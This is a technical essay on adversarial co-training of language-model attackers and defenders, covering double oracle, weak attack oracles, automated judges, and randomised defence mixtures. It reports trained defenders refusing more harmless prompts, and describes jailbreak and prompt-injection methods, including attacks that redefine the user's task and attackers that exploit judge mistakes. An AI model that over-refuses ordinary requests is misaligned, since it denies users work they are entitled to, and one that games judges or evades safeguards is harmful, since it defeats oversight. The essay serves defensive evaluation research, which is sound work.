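If shared weights remove the pressure on the defender, defenders trained that way should do worse on outside tests. They did at 3 billion parameters, where the failure rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests was 94.9% before training, 88.5% with shared weights and 72.1% with separate adapters. At larger sizes, shared weights did slightly better than separate adapters, with failure rates of 72.6% compared with 75.6% at 7 billion parameters and 66.1% compared with 70.6% at 14 billion. On the DAN jailbreaks,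 separate adapters did better at all three sizes, but by only two to four points at the larger two.

Self-RedTeam also does much worse in these figures than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where the 7-billion-parameter model failed on about half of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The two teams used different versions of the test or the training, so the size of the adapters' advantage may depend on the set-up.

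Training with separate adapters has its own instability, so keeping the roles apart does not guarantee that training will settle on a useful model. In one run on the 7-billion model with larger adapters, the results were good after 50 training steps, but by step 100 the defender complied with only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and the automatic judge counted every WildJailbreak attack as a success. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce long strings of exclamation marks.

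*Reflections and Fragments*, the October 2026 follow-up, has authors from both sides of this argument, including Liu and Jaques, and uses separate adapters for the attacker and defender throughout. The roles' gradients therefore cannot interfere directly, and each role affects the other only through the text it writes. The main experiments compare the trained roles with the untrained model, not with a shared-weights version, so they do not measure how much the separation contributed. Training still made the defenders more likely to refuse harmless prompts, even though it included harmless conversations. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for the Qwen defender and from 0.1% to 10.6% for the Gemma defender.

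### Does the defender need to mix?

Double oracle produces a mixture of defences, but both safety theorems describe a single defender. The difference comes from who moves first. A rock-paper-scissors player must randomise because the opponent might guess the throw, but wouldn't need to after seeing the opponent's throw. A language model sees the prompt before it answers, so it doesn't need to randomise at that point.

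For a defender with no limits on what it can compute, the mathematics confirms this. Against any attacker strategy $\pi_A$, the defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt:

$$\max_{\pi_D} \sum_x \pi_A(x) \sum_y \pi_D(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_x \pi_A(x)\, \max_y r(x,y).$$

The inner sum is an average of scores, and an average never exceeds the largest of them. The defender can therefore pick one best answer for each prompt and give it every time. La Malfa and colleagues use this step to construct their ideal defender, and *MAGIC*'s subgame-perfect condition also implies it.

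In the table of three defences and three attacks, such a defender would read the prompt and reply to a1 as d1 does, to a2 as d2 does and to a3 as d3 does. It would let each attack through 10% of the time, while the equal mixture, which draws one of the three specialists at random, lets each through 50% of the time.

A real network may be unable to do this, because the same parameters produce its answers to all prompts. A change that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another, so the answers can no longer be optimised one prompt at a time. Suppose the only networks of a given size that training can produce are d1, d2 and d3. Each has a worst case of 90%, while the mixture has a worst case of 50% and is the best available defence.

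The order of moves has changed too. The defender still answers after seeing the prompt, but the developer fixes the network's parameters before the attacker writes it, so the attacker can study the network and choose the prompt it handles worst. When defences are complete networks, the defender moves first and again benefits from being unpredictable.

This is why von Neumann's minimax theorem needs mixtures. It requires that for any two strategies a player has, the player also has one whose result against every opponent is the average of theirs. An unlimited defender meets this condition without mixing whole models, because it can give each answer with the average of the probabilities that the two original defenders gave it. Networks of a fixed size usually do not meet it. Averaging the parameters of d1 and d2 gives a network that may behave like neither, and there may be no network of that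 size whose answers follow the average of their distributions. Without mixtures, the defender in the table can guarantee only 90% and the attacker only 10%, so the game has no single value. If each player can draw a network at random, both can guarantee 50%.

Limited memory creates the same need. *Reflections and Fragments* defines the value of its game over mixtures of whole plans, where a plan fixes the defender's response to everything it might observe during a conversation. When the defender forgets earlier messages, randomising separately at each message is not always equivalent. Suppose a harmful recipe has two parts, and either part alone is harmless and useful to some people. A defender that sees only the current message can follow a plan that refuses the first part or a plan that refuses the second. Either plan stops the attacker but turns away the harmless users who need the refused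 part. If the defender tosses a coin at the start of the conversation and keeps to the chosen plan, the attacker never gets both parts, and each group of harmless users gets its answer half the time. If it tosses a new coin for every message, the attacker gets both parts in a quarter of conversations.

A defender with access to the conversation history does not need to randomize, since it can answer whichever part comes first and refuse the other. More capacity can likewise replace three specialists with one model that handles all three attacks. Storing three networks takes as much memory as storing one network three times the size of each, and training the larger network might produce something like the generalist d4, which at 40% beats the mixture. However, the larger network would need more computation per request, because the mixture runs only one small network at a time. A fair comparison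 would therefore have to fix both memory and computation per request.

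## How strong must the training attacker be, and how can that be checked?

The quality of a defence, whether one network or a mixture, is limited by the quality of the search for attacks that could beat it. In double oracle, the attack oracle does this search, and it may miss the best attack if it is a trained language model.

### What an imperfect oracle still guarantees

The proof that double oracle stops at an equilibrium survives if the oracles' errors are small. Let $M(p,q)$ be the average success rate when the defender plays the mixture $p$ and the attacker plays $q$, and let $v$ be that rate at the equilibrium of the restricted game. Suppose the attack oracle returns an attack $a'$ whose success rate against $p$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the defence oracle returns a defence $d'$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to $q$. The algorithm stops when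 neither improves on $v$, so $M(p,a') \le v$ and $M(d',q) \ge v$. Then

$$\max_{a \in A} M(p,a) \le M(p,a') + \varepsilon \le v + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_{d \in D} M(d,q) \ge M(d',q) - \varepsilon \ge v - \varepsilon.$$

The attacker and defender strategies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone. If the algorithm reports a success rate of 30% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, no attack succeeds against this defender more than 35% of the time. If the measured success rates are off by up to two points, the limit rises to 37%.

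Only the attack oracle's error affects the estimate of the defender's worst case. A poor attack oracle can make the current defence look safer than it is, while a poor defence oracle can only miss a better defence.

The proof also uses the oracles only at the final mixtures, so the training attacker has to be nearly as good as the best attack against the finished defence. Its success against an undefended model doesn't matter. A developer who wants to promise a worst case to within five points needs an attacker within five points of the best, but nobody knows how well the best attack would do.

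### False convergence

Suppose the attack oracle in the game with three defences and three attacks can never find a2, perhaps because the attacker model was never trained on anything like it. The first two rounds go as before. In round 3, the defender plays d1 one third of the time and d3 two thirds of the time, which holds a1 and a3 to a 36.7% success rate each. An exact oracle would now return a2, but this one finds nothing better than a1 and a3. The defence oracle finds nothing new either, so the algorithm stops. The measured gap between the bounds is zero, and the reported worst case is 36.7%. But a2 succeeds against this mixture with probability 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.9, or 76.7%.

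The bound still holds because the oracle's error is 40 points, but the output does not show that error. A defender who chose among the three defences with equal probability, without running the algorithm, would have had a worst case of 50%.

The missing attack also distorts the choice of defences. Suppose d4, the generalist that lets every attack through 40% of the time, is available. Against the attacker's mixture of a1 and a3, d1 and d3 let through only 36.7%, so a perfect defence oracle rejects d4, although d4's true worst case is far lower than that of the mixture of d1 and d3.

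The usual stopping rules do not detect this. Bighashdel and colleagues mention stopping PSRO once the estimated gain from a better response falls below a threshold. If the estimate comes from the same oracle that trained the population, it misses any better response that the oracle cannot find.

Something similar seems to have happened with Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Its developers fine-tuned a detector with a minimax objective to make it sensitive to adaptive attackers, and reported that it missed almost no attacks. Their tests included adaptive attacks, but apparently none like those that Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker later found, which redefine the user's task while claiming to help with it. These attacks got past the detector every time.

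The error can be very large. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), fixed templates never succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, while a trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time against the same defence. The test conditions differ, so these figures do not give an exact error, but anyone who had tested only the templates would have concluded that the defence was nearly perfect.

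### Training a new attacker against the finished defender

The most direct check is to train a new attacker against a frozen player, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind did in *Approximate exploitability*. Their attacker combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and it can use the frozen player's policy during the search. Developers can likewise give a test attacker more access to a model than a real attacker would have.

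Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on games small enough to compute the exact answer. Their neural-network attacker found most, but not all, of the available gain. In Leduc poker, it found 86% against a player who acts at random and 93% against a trained player. In Liar's Dice, it found 94% and 97%.

In a much larger version of poker, the trained attacker found 69% of the available gain against a player who always calls, while local best response, an older method that uses a shallow search and a poker-specific rule of thumb, found 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% and local best response found 65%. Each method missed about a third of the gain against one of the two players, so a tester should run several kinds of attack and report the highest result.

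A new attacker can also fail completely because it has no wins to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess. An attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They attribute the failures to the attacker never winning a game and so never receiving a useful reward. The chess program was not especially strong. Its network alone lost to the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine, and even with search it could not beat settings above level 5.

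CoER's final test has the same problem, since its attacker almost never succeeded against the finished defender. That attacker also started from a checkpoint saved during co-training, so it may have kept trying the kinds of attack the defender had already seen.

To give the attacker a better start, Timbers and colleagues suggest first training its network on games that the frozen program plays against itself. *Learning to Inject* compares each candidate attack with the best one so far, so the attacker learns which of two failures came closer. A developer can also check the attacker by running it on a defender with a planted weakness. If it cannot find that weakness, its failure against the real defender is only weak evidence that the defender is secure.

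### Playing saved versions against each other

Success rates during co-training are hard to interpret, because a fall can mean that the defender improved or that the attacker got worse. Cross-play separates the two by testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. Comparing attackers against the same defender shows whether the attackers improved, and comparing defenders against the same attacker shows whether the defenders did. The Go experiments used cross-play to look for old attacks that had started to work again, and GPT-Red's developers used it to confirm that later attackers were better against all saved defenders.

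In CoER, Zhang and colleagues tested six attackers against each defender and found that the attackers' ranking depended on the defender. The attacker that does best against the untrained model is therefore not always the best for testing the trained model.

Cross-play covers only attacks that somebody has already found. In the example of false convergence, a table of every stored attack against every stored defence would show nothing wrong, because a2 is not in it.

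A strong opponent can also be a poor test of a defender. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium player against a weak trained one. The near-equilibrium player won only 30% of what a best response could have won in Leduc poker, and 87% in Liar's Dice. An equilibrium strategy is not tailored to any particular weakness, so a defender can do fairly well against an equilibrium mixture of attackers and still be very easy to exploit.

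### Counting attempts

Two defences with the same attack success rate for a single attempt can differ greatly under repeated attack. Suppose each lets through 5% of attacks, but the first always fails on 5% of the test cases and never on the rest, while the second fails 5% of the time on every case. After 50 independent attempts per case, the first has lost 5% of the cases and the second about 92%. Testers should therefore plot the share of cases lost against the number of attempts.

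CoER's finished defender lost 5% of cases within eight attempts. The number of lost cases was still rising when the test ended, from 15 after two attempts to 37 after four and 59 after eight, so 5% is not an upper limit on losses with more attempts.

How the attacker uses its attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues gave the same frozen attacker a fixed number of queries, to use either for independent attempts or for revising one attack after each reply. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage was largest at high query counts. A curve drawn from independent attempts would therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker who learns from failures. The curve also gives little information about kinds of attack that the test attacker never tries, however many attempts it gets.

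### Attackers from outside the training run

An attacker that starts from the same model as the defender may share its blind spots. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of CoER, in which both sides started from Qwen3.5-9B. In their test, GPT-5.4 found far more weaknesses than the co-trained attackers did. But a different model has its own tendencies, and safety training makes many commercial models less likely to write attacks.

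Human attackers are the most independent of the training run. Nasr and colleagues report that people found attacks the researchers' own search missed, and recommend telling human attackers how the defence works. But human testing is expensive, and its result depends on who takes part and for how long. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red beat the human competitors' results on a fixed set of scenarios, but warn that people may invent scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

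### The judge is part of the game

An automatic judge decides who won, and training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Suppose both oracles are exact, but the judge misses most of a3's successes against d1 and records a 10% success rate where the true rate is 90%. Double oracle then finds the equilibrium of the recorded game, in which the defender plays d1 two thirds of the time and d2 one third. The reported worst case is 36.7%, but a3's true success rate is 76.7%. These figures match those in the example of false convergence, even though the search here is exact. A new attacker trained with the same judge would miss the problem too, because the judge gives a3 a success rate of only 23.3% against this mixture.

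Attackers can also benefit from a judge's mistakes. An attacker could ask the model to translate forbidden content that is already in the prompt. A judge that looks only at the answer would count this as a success, although the answer only repeats what the attacker supplied. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks during training, along with conversations that no real user is likely to have. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker won by exploiting the scoring rule. The program's rules left the attacker's dead stones on the board for scoring, whereas human players would have removed them and counted the game as a loss for the attacker.

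Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, because the classifiers usually used as judges can themselves be attacked. Testing with a different judge, as Liu and colleagues did, guards against mistakes that only the training judge makes, but both judges may miss the same kind of harm. For agents that use tools, a program can check whether the attacker's goal was carried out, as in CoER. This check is hard to fool, but it doesn't detect other damage.

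### Which attacks are allowed

Exploitability is defined only relative to a set of allowed attacks. Allowing more attacks can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it, since the attacker can ignore the new ones. In CoER, the defender before supervised fine-tuning lost 14.2% of cases when the attacker could plant one injection per task and 27.5% when there was no cap. After fine-tuning, it lost less than 0.2% in both settings. GPT-Red may edit only one tool response, or a few files without special privileges, so its results don't measure robustness to an intruder who controls several sources at once.

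Exploitability can become useless as a measure if the attacker's effort is unlimited. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also reporting how much training an attacker needs to find the weakness. For language models, a curve of attack success against queries or computation serves the same purpose. A defence that holds only until an attacker has used a day's computation on a GPU cluster might satisfy a developer protecting a low-value product, but it would not satisfy Nasr and colleagues.

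### From benchmark averages to an equilibrium claim

Most papers report the average success rate on fixed sets of attacks, but an equilibrium claim concerns the most successful allowed attack, and the average may not reflect that attack's success rate. In the table of three defences, every defence and every mixture of them lets through exactly 50% on average over the three attacks. A benchmark containing the three attacks in equal numbers would therefore give d1 alone the same score as the equal mixture, even though the worst case is 90% for d1 and 50% for the mixture.

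Small tests add statistical uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in none of 40 cases, its true success rate could still be about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to the tested attack and does not account for the oracle's possible failure to find a stronger one.

A low attack success rate also has to be reported with a measure of usefulness. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier co-trained defender, Lifelong Defender, on their agent tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against one version only 0.8% of the time, but that version completed only 5.7% of the tasks without an attack.

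The table lists the tests that language-model teams ran on their own systems.

| Test | Systems and details |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of attacks | All the systems below |
| Search that adapts to the finished defender | Self-RedTeam (PAIR, AutoDAN, X-Teaming), MAGIC (PAIR), AdvGame (PAIR, GCG), PIPETTE (TAP, genetic search), GPT-Red (GPT-Red itself, with queries) |
| Attacker training against the finished defender | RETA (three of six adaptive attacks), CoER (continued from a co-training checkpoint) |
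| Cross-play | CoER (six attackers), GPT-Red (successive checkpoints), ARLAS (final agents and attackers of each method), Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (two methods) |
| Success by number of attempts | CoER (one to eight), GPT-Red |
| Attacker built on another model | CoER (GPT-5.4), Self-RedTeam (GPT-4o as planner) |
| Human attackers | GPT-Red (recorded attacks, written for earlier models) |

CoER and GPT-Red each went through five of the seven kinds of test, more than any other system in the table. CoER's five did not include human attackers.

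All of these tests measure what an attacker could gain. To claim an equilibrium, a team would also need to freeze the attackers and train a new defender against their mixture. A developer who only wants to limit successful attacks can skip this test, because the worst case does not depend on the defence oracle's error. Without the test, though, a team cannot tell whether training reached an equilibrium or stopped at a defence that a longer run would have improved.

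## Can a mixture of defences be deployed?

Double oracle returns several defences with a probability for each, but developers usually ship one model. A developer can use the mixture by sampling a defence for each query, or by sampling one per user or per day. Alternatively, they can run all the defences on every query, or train one new model against the mixture of attackers that double oracle also returns.

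Drawing a model at random for every query comes closest to the theory, in which the attacker knows the probabilities but not which model was drawn. The developer has to store all the models but runs only one per request. However, the same user may get different behaviour from one message to the next, and an attacker can resend a failed prompt in the hope of reaching a weaker defence.

Drawing a defence once per user gives consistent behaviour but lets an attacker study that one defence. In the table of three defences and three attacks, an attacker who identifies d1 can switch to a3, which succeeds against it 90% of the time. A daily draw for everyone has the same problem, because one attacker can identify the day's defence and tell the others.

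Running the defences together is much stronger if each can block a request. Attack a1 gets past d1, d2 and d3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. If these successes are independent, it gets past all three 4.5% of the time. Even if they are not, it succeeds at most 10% of the time, its success rate against d1 alone. The same holds for a2 and a3. But every request now takes three model runs, and mistaken refusals add up, so three defences that each refuse 3% of harmless requests may together refuse up to 9%. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defences, notes that methods which avoid fine-tuning often need several passes or extra model calls for a single query. Blocking also suits filters better than complete models, because complete models write different answers and the developer needs another rule for choosing which one to send.

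### Training one model against the attackers' mixture

The remaining option produces a single model, but that model may be easy to exploit. In the table, the attackers' equilibrium mixture uses a1, a2 and a3 equally often and succeeds half the time against each specialist. So d1 is a best response to the mixture, even though its worst-case attack success rate is 90%.

This happens whenever the defender's equilibrium strategy is mixed. Every defence that it plays with positive probability must be a best response to the attackers' mixture, or the defender would gain by shifting probability to a better one. A developer who trains against that mixture therefore has no reason to prefer the defender's mixture to any single defence in it. A small error in the attack probabilities is enough to break the tie. If the developer trains with 34% of a1 and 33% each of a2 and a3, d1 looks best, at 49.6%.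 A test on the same attacks would give the same figure, and the developer would conclude that the new model had matched the value of the game.

If only one defence is a best response to the attackers' equilibrium mixture, it must be the equilibrium defence. Adding d4, the generalist at 40%, creates this case, and training one model against the mixture is then the right approach. The developer cannot tell from the training results which case applies, so they have to train a new attacker against the finished model to find out.

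### Randomised classifiers

The theory of when it helps to choose randomly between models comes mostly from image recognition. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a two-label classifier and an attacker who can move each input a short distance. They assume that the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input it moves or for how far it moves them. Without a penalty, the attacker has no reason to avoid pointless changes, so there can be a trivial equilibrium in which it pushes every input towards the boundary between the labels.

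With the penalty, they prove that no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. The attacker moves only inputs near the boundary, just far enough to change how they are classified. The defender's best reply is to relabel the zone where those inputs land, which makes the old attack no longer optimal. They then prove that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier $h_1$. The mixture puts most of its weight on $h_1$ and the rest on $h_2$, the best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$. In a small drawn example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points, an adversarially trained one on seven, and a half-and-half mixture on an average of 6.5.

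On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, but lost three points of accuracy on clean images. The theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomise and that the defender can use any classifier with a continuous scoring function, a far larger set than the networks of a given size.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, removed the penalty and let both sides randomise. They assume that the loss lies between zero and some maximum, and that it is upper semi-continuous in the input, which means roughly that it cannot suddenly rise as an input moves away from a point. Counting errors satisfies this for neural networks with continuous activation functions. Under these conditions the order of play stops mattering:

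$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[l(\theta,(x,y))\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a distribution over classifiers $\theta$, $Q$ is a distribution of attacked inputs that the attacker can reach, and $l$ is the loss. An approximate equilibrium therefore exists for any desired accuracy. An exact one exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of possible parameters is compact (closed and bounded, for a network's weights) and the loss is also lower semi-continuous in the parameters.

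Their example puts half the data at position 0 with label −1, and a quarter each at −1 and +1 with label +1. The attacker can move every point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only on the far left, the other only on the far right. If the defender uses either one alone, the attacker can make it wrong on every point. If the defender tosses a coin between them, a point at 0 can move left and fool one classifier or right and fool the other, but not both, so the error rate falls to 75%. The benefit depends on having only these two classifiers. One that always answers −1, which corresponds to d4 in the table, would be wrong on just half the data without any randomness.

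In Meunier and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 test, mixtures scored a little over one point higher than a single adversarially trained network, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long to train.

### Objections to the gains

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that Pinot and colleagues had tested their mixture with an unsuitable attack, which followed the gradient of the members' average loss. If moving an image one way fools one classifier and moving it another way fools the other, the average direction may fool neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's replacement, ARC, works through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise. For one network type, the single adversarially trained model classified 45.7% of images correctly under attack, while the mixture scored 61.1% under the old attack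 and 40.7% under ARC. Under ARC, the mixture did worse than the single model for all five network types and on all four image collections tested. This is another example of the weak-oracle problem, because randomising had made attacks harder to find and the testers mistook that for robustness.

The same researchers then worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of inputs on which the attacker can fool each classifier. Let $\rho$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but cannot fool both with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that mixing helps if and only if

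$$\rho > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

The best mixture is then an even coin toss, with an error rate under attack of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-\rho)$. Suppose the attacker can fool each classifier on 50% of images, and 20% of all images require a different change for each classifier. The coin toss lowers the error rate from 50% to 40%. If the attacker could fool the second classifier on 80% of images, the developer should use only the first.

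Pinot and colleagues' second classifier had almost no robustness of its own, so $\eta_2$ was close to 1 and the condition was very hard to meet. In general $\rho$ tends to be small, because attacks on one model often work on another. Dbouk and Shanbhag improved robustness by training each new member on attacks against the whole mixture so far and then recomputing the weights, which resembles double oracle's loop. A mixture of four such networks classified 52.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under ARC, compared with 48.7% for one network. An ensemble that averaged the outputs of all four did equally well but needed four times the computation per image. Unlike a random draw, an averaged ensemble can also be less robust than its weakest member.

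With two labels, choosing among classifiers at random is never necessary in principle. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that for every such mixture there is a weighted vote of the same classifiers that does at least as well. A filter that labels prompts harmful or harmless is a two-label classifier, so a developer who can run several filters on each prompt should look for the right weighted vote. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove the randomness, by making the random draws once, fixing them, and taking the majority answer. The 2023 result does not hold for more than two labels. Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct data on which randomising makes the best achievable error rate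 significantly lower, although their analysis covers only discrete data.

### When one success is enough

In all of this theory, the attacker gets a single attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that other researchers let the attacker make $N$ independent attempts and count one error as a win, which becomes easier as soon as the right answer has a probability below 1. Jailbreaks usually work like this, since an attacker needs the forbidden answer only once.

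The next table gives the best attacker's success rate, in per cent, with one attempt and with three. It assumes that attempts succeed independently once the defence is fixed and, in the last row, that getting past one defence is independent of getting past the others.

| Deployment | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| d1 alone | 90 | 99.9 |
| Equal mixture, new draw for each query | 50 | 87.5 |
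| Equal mixture, one draw kept | 50 | 95.5 |
| d4 alone | 40 | 78.4 |
| d1, d2 and d3 together, each able to block | 4.5 | 12.9 |

If the developer draws a new defence for each query, every attempt fails half the time, so all three fail with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. If the developer keeps one draw, the attacker can try a1, a2 and a3 in turn without working out which defence they face. The three attempts fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, in an order that depends on the defence, so all three fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045.

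Keeping the draw is better against an attacker who knows only one attack. Three tries with a3 succeed 71.5% of the time on average against a kept draw, but 87.5% against new draws. Keeping the draw is also better against an attacker who splits a harmful request into pieces, because a new draw for every message may let each piece through. The safer rule therefore depends on whether attackers vary their attacks or split their requests.

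The one-attempt column gives the two ways of drawing the same score, so a developer who optimised it could not choose between them. The payoff should instead be the probability of at least one success within the attacker's budget of attempts. For a kept draw and a plan of $n$ attacks $s = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, it is

$$W(p,s) = \sum_{d} p_d \Big[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - M(d,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

This is still an average over defences, so double oracle works as before, except that the attack oracle must now search over whole plans. The new payoff can change whether a mixture is better than a single defence. Suppose d4 let every attack through 60% of the time instead of 40%. On single attempts the equal mixture would be better, because it lets through only 50%. With three attempts and a kept draw, d4 would be better, because the attacker's success rate would be 93.6% against d4 and 95.5% against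 the mixture.

If the defender draws a new defence from the mixture for each query, the attacker does best by repeating the single best attack. Over $n$ queries, that attack succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-u)^n$, where $u$ is the worst-case attack success rate on one attempt. The mixture with the lowest $u$ also minimises this probability, so the single-attempt game gives the right mixture and only understates the attacker's chance of success.

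The budget $n$ is partly the developer's choice. Suppose the developer suspends the account after a failed attempt with probability $c$, and the attacker otherwise keeps going. The overall success rate is

$$\frac{u}{1-(1-u)(1-c)}.$$

If each failed attempt ends the attack with probability $c$, an attacker facing the equal mixture redrawn at each query eventually succeeds 91% of the time when $c$ is 0.1 and 67% when $c$ is 0.5. The success rate falls to the single-attempt figure of 50% only if every failure ends the attack, as at a police checkpoint. An attacker who can easily open new accounts regains most of the advantage of repeated attempts.

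### Randomised safeguards for language models

Moving-target defence keeps changing the system under attack. For language models, the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as choosing at random among several models to answer each query, or varying one model's parameters or internal representations. *DiffuGuard* (2025) measured a different kind of randomness, inside a single model. It studied diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over repeated passes. On all four models tested, choosing more randomly which words to mask again lowered the attack success rate but made the text worse. An attacker facing one such model still faces the same weaknesses every time, so this result is weak evidence about choosing at random among models with different weaknesses.

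ARLAS, CoER and GPT-Red all train with populations, but each ends with a single defender. Dbouk and Shanbhag's condition suggests that choosing at random among a run's saved defenders would add little. In the Go experiments, and apparently in most of the language-model runs, later defenders stopped nearly everything that earlier ones stopped. The gap $|\eta_1-\eta_2|$ between an old defender and the newest is then large, while $\rho$ is small, because few attacks beat the newest defender and fail against an older one. The best weights would therefore put all the probability on the newest model. A useful mixture would need defenders that are about equally strong and fail on different attacks, for example models that started from different base models or trained against different kinds of attack. To test such a mixture, the developer would have to give an attacker who knows the probabilities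 the same number of attempts against the mixture and against its best member, and count the cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.
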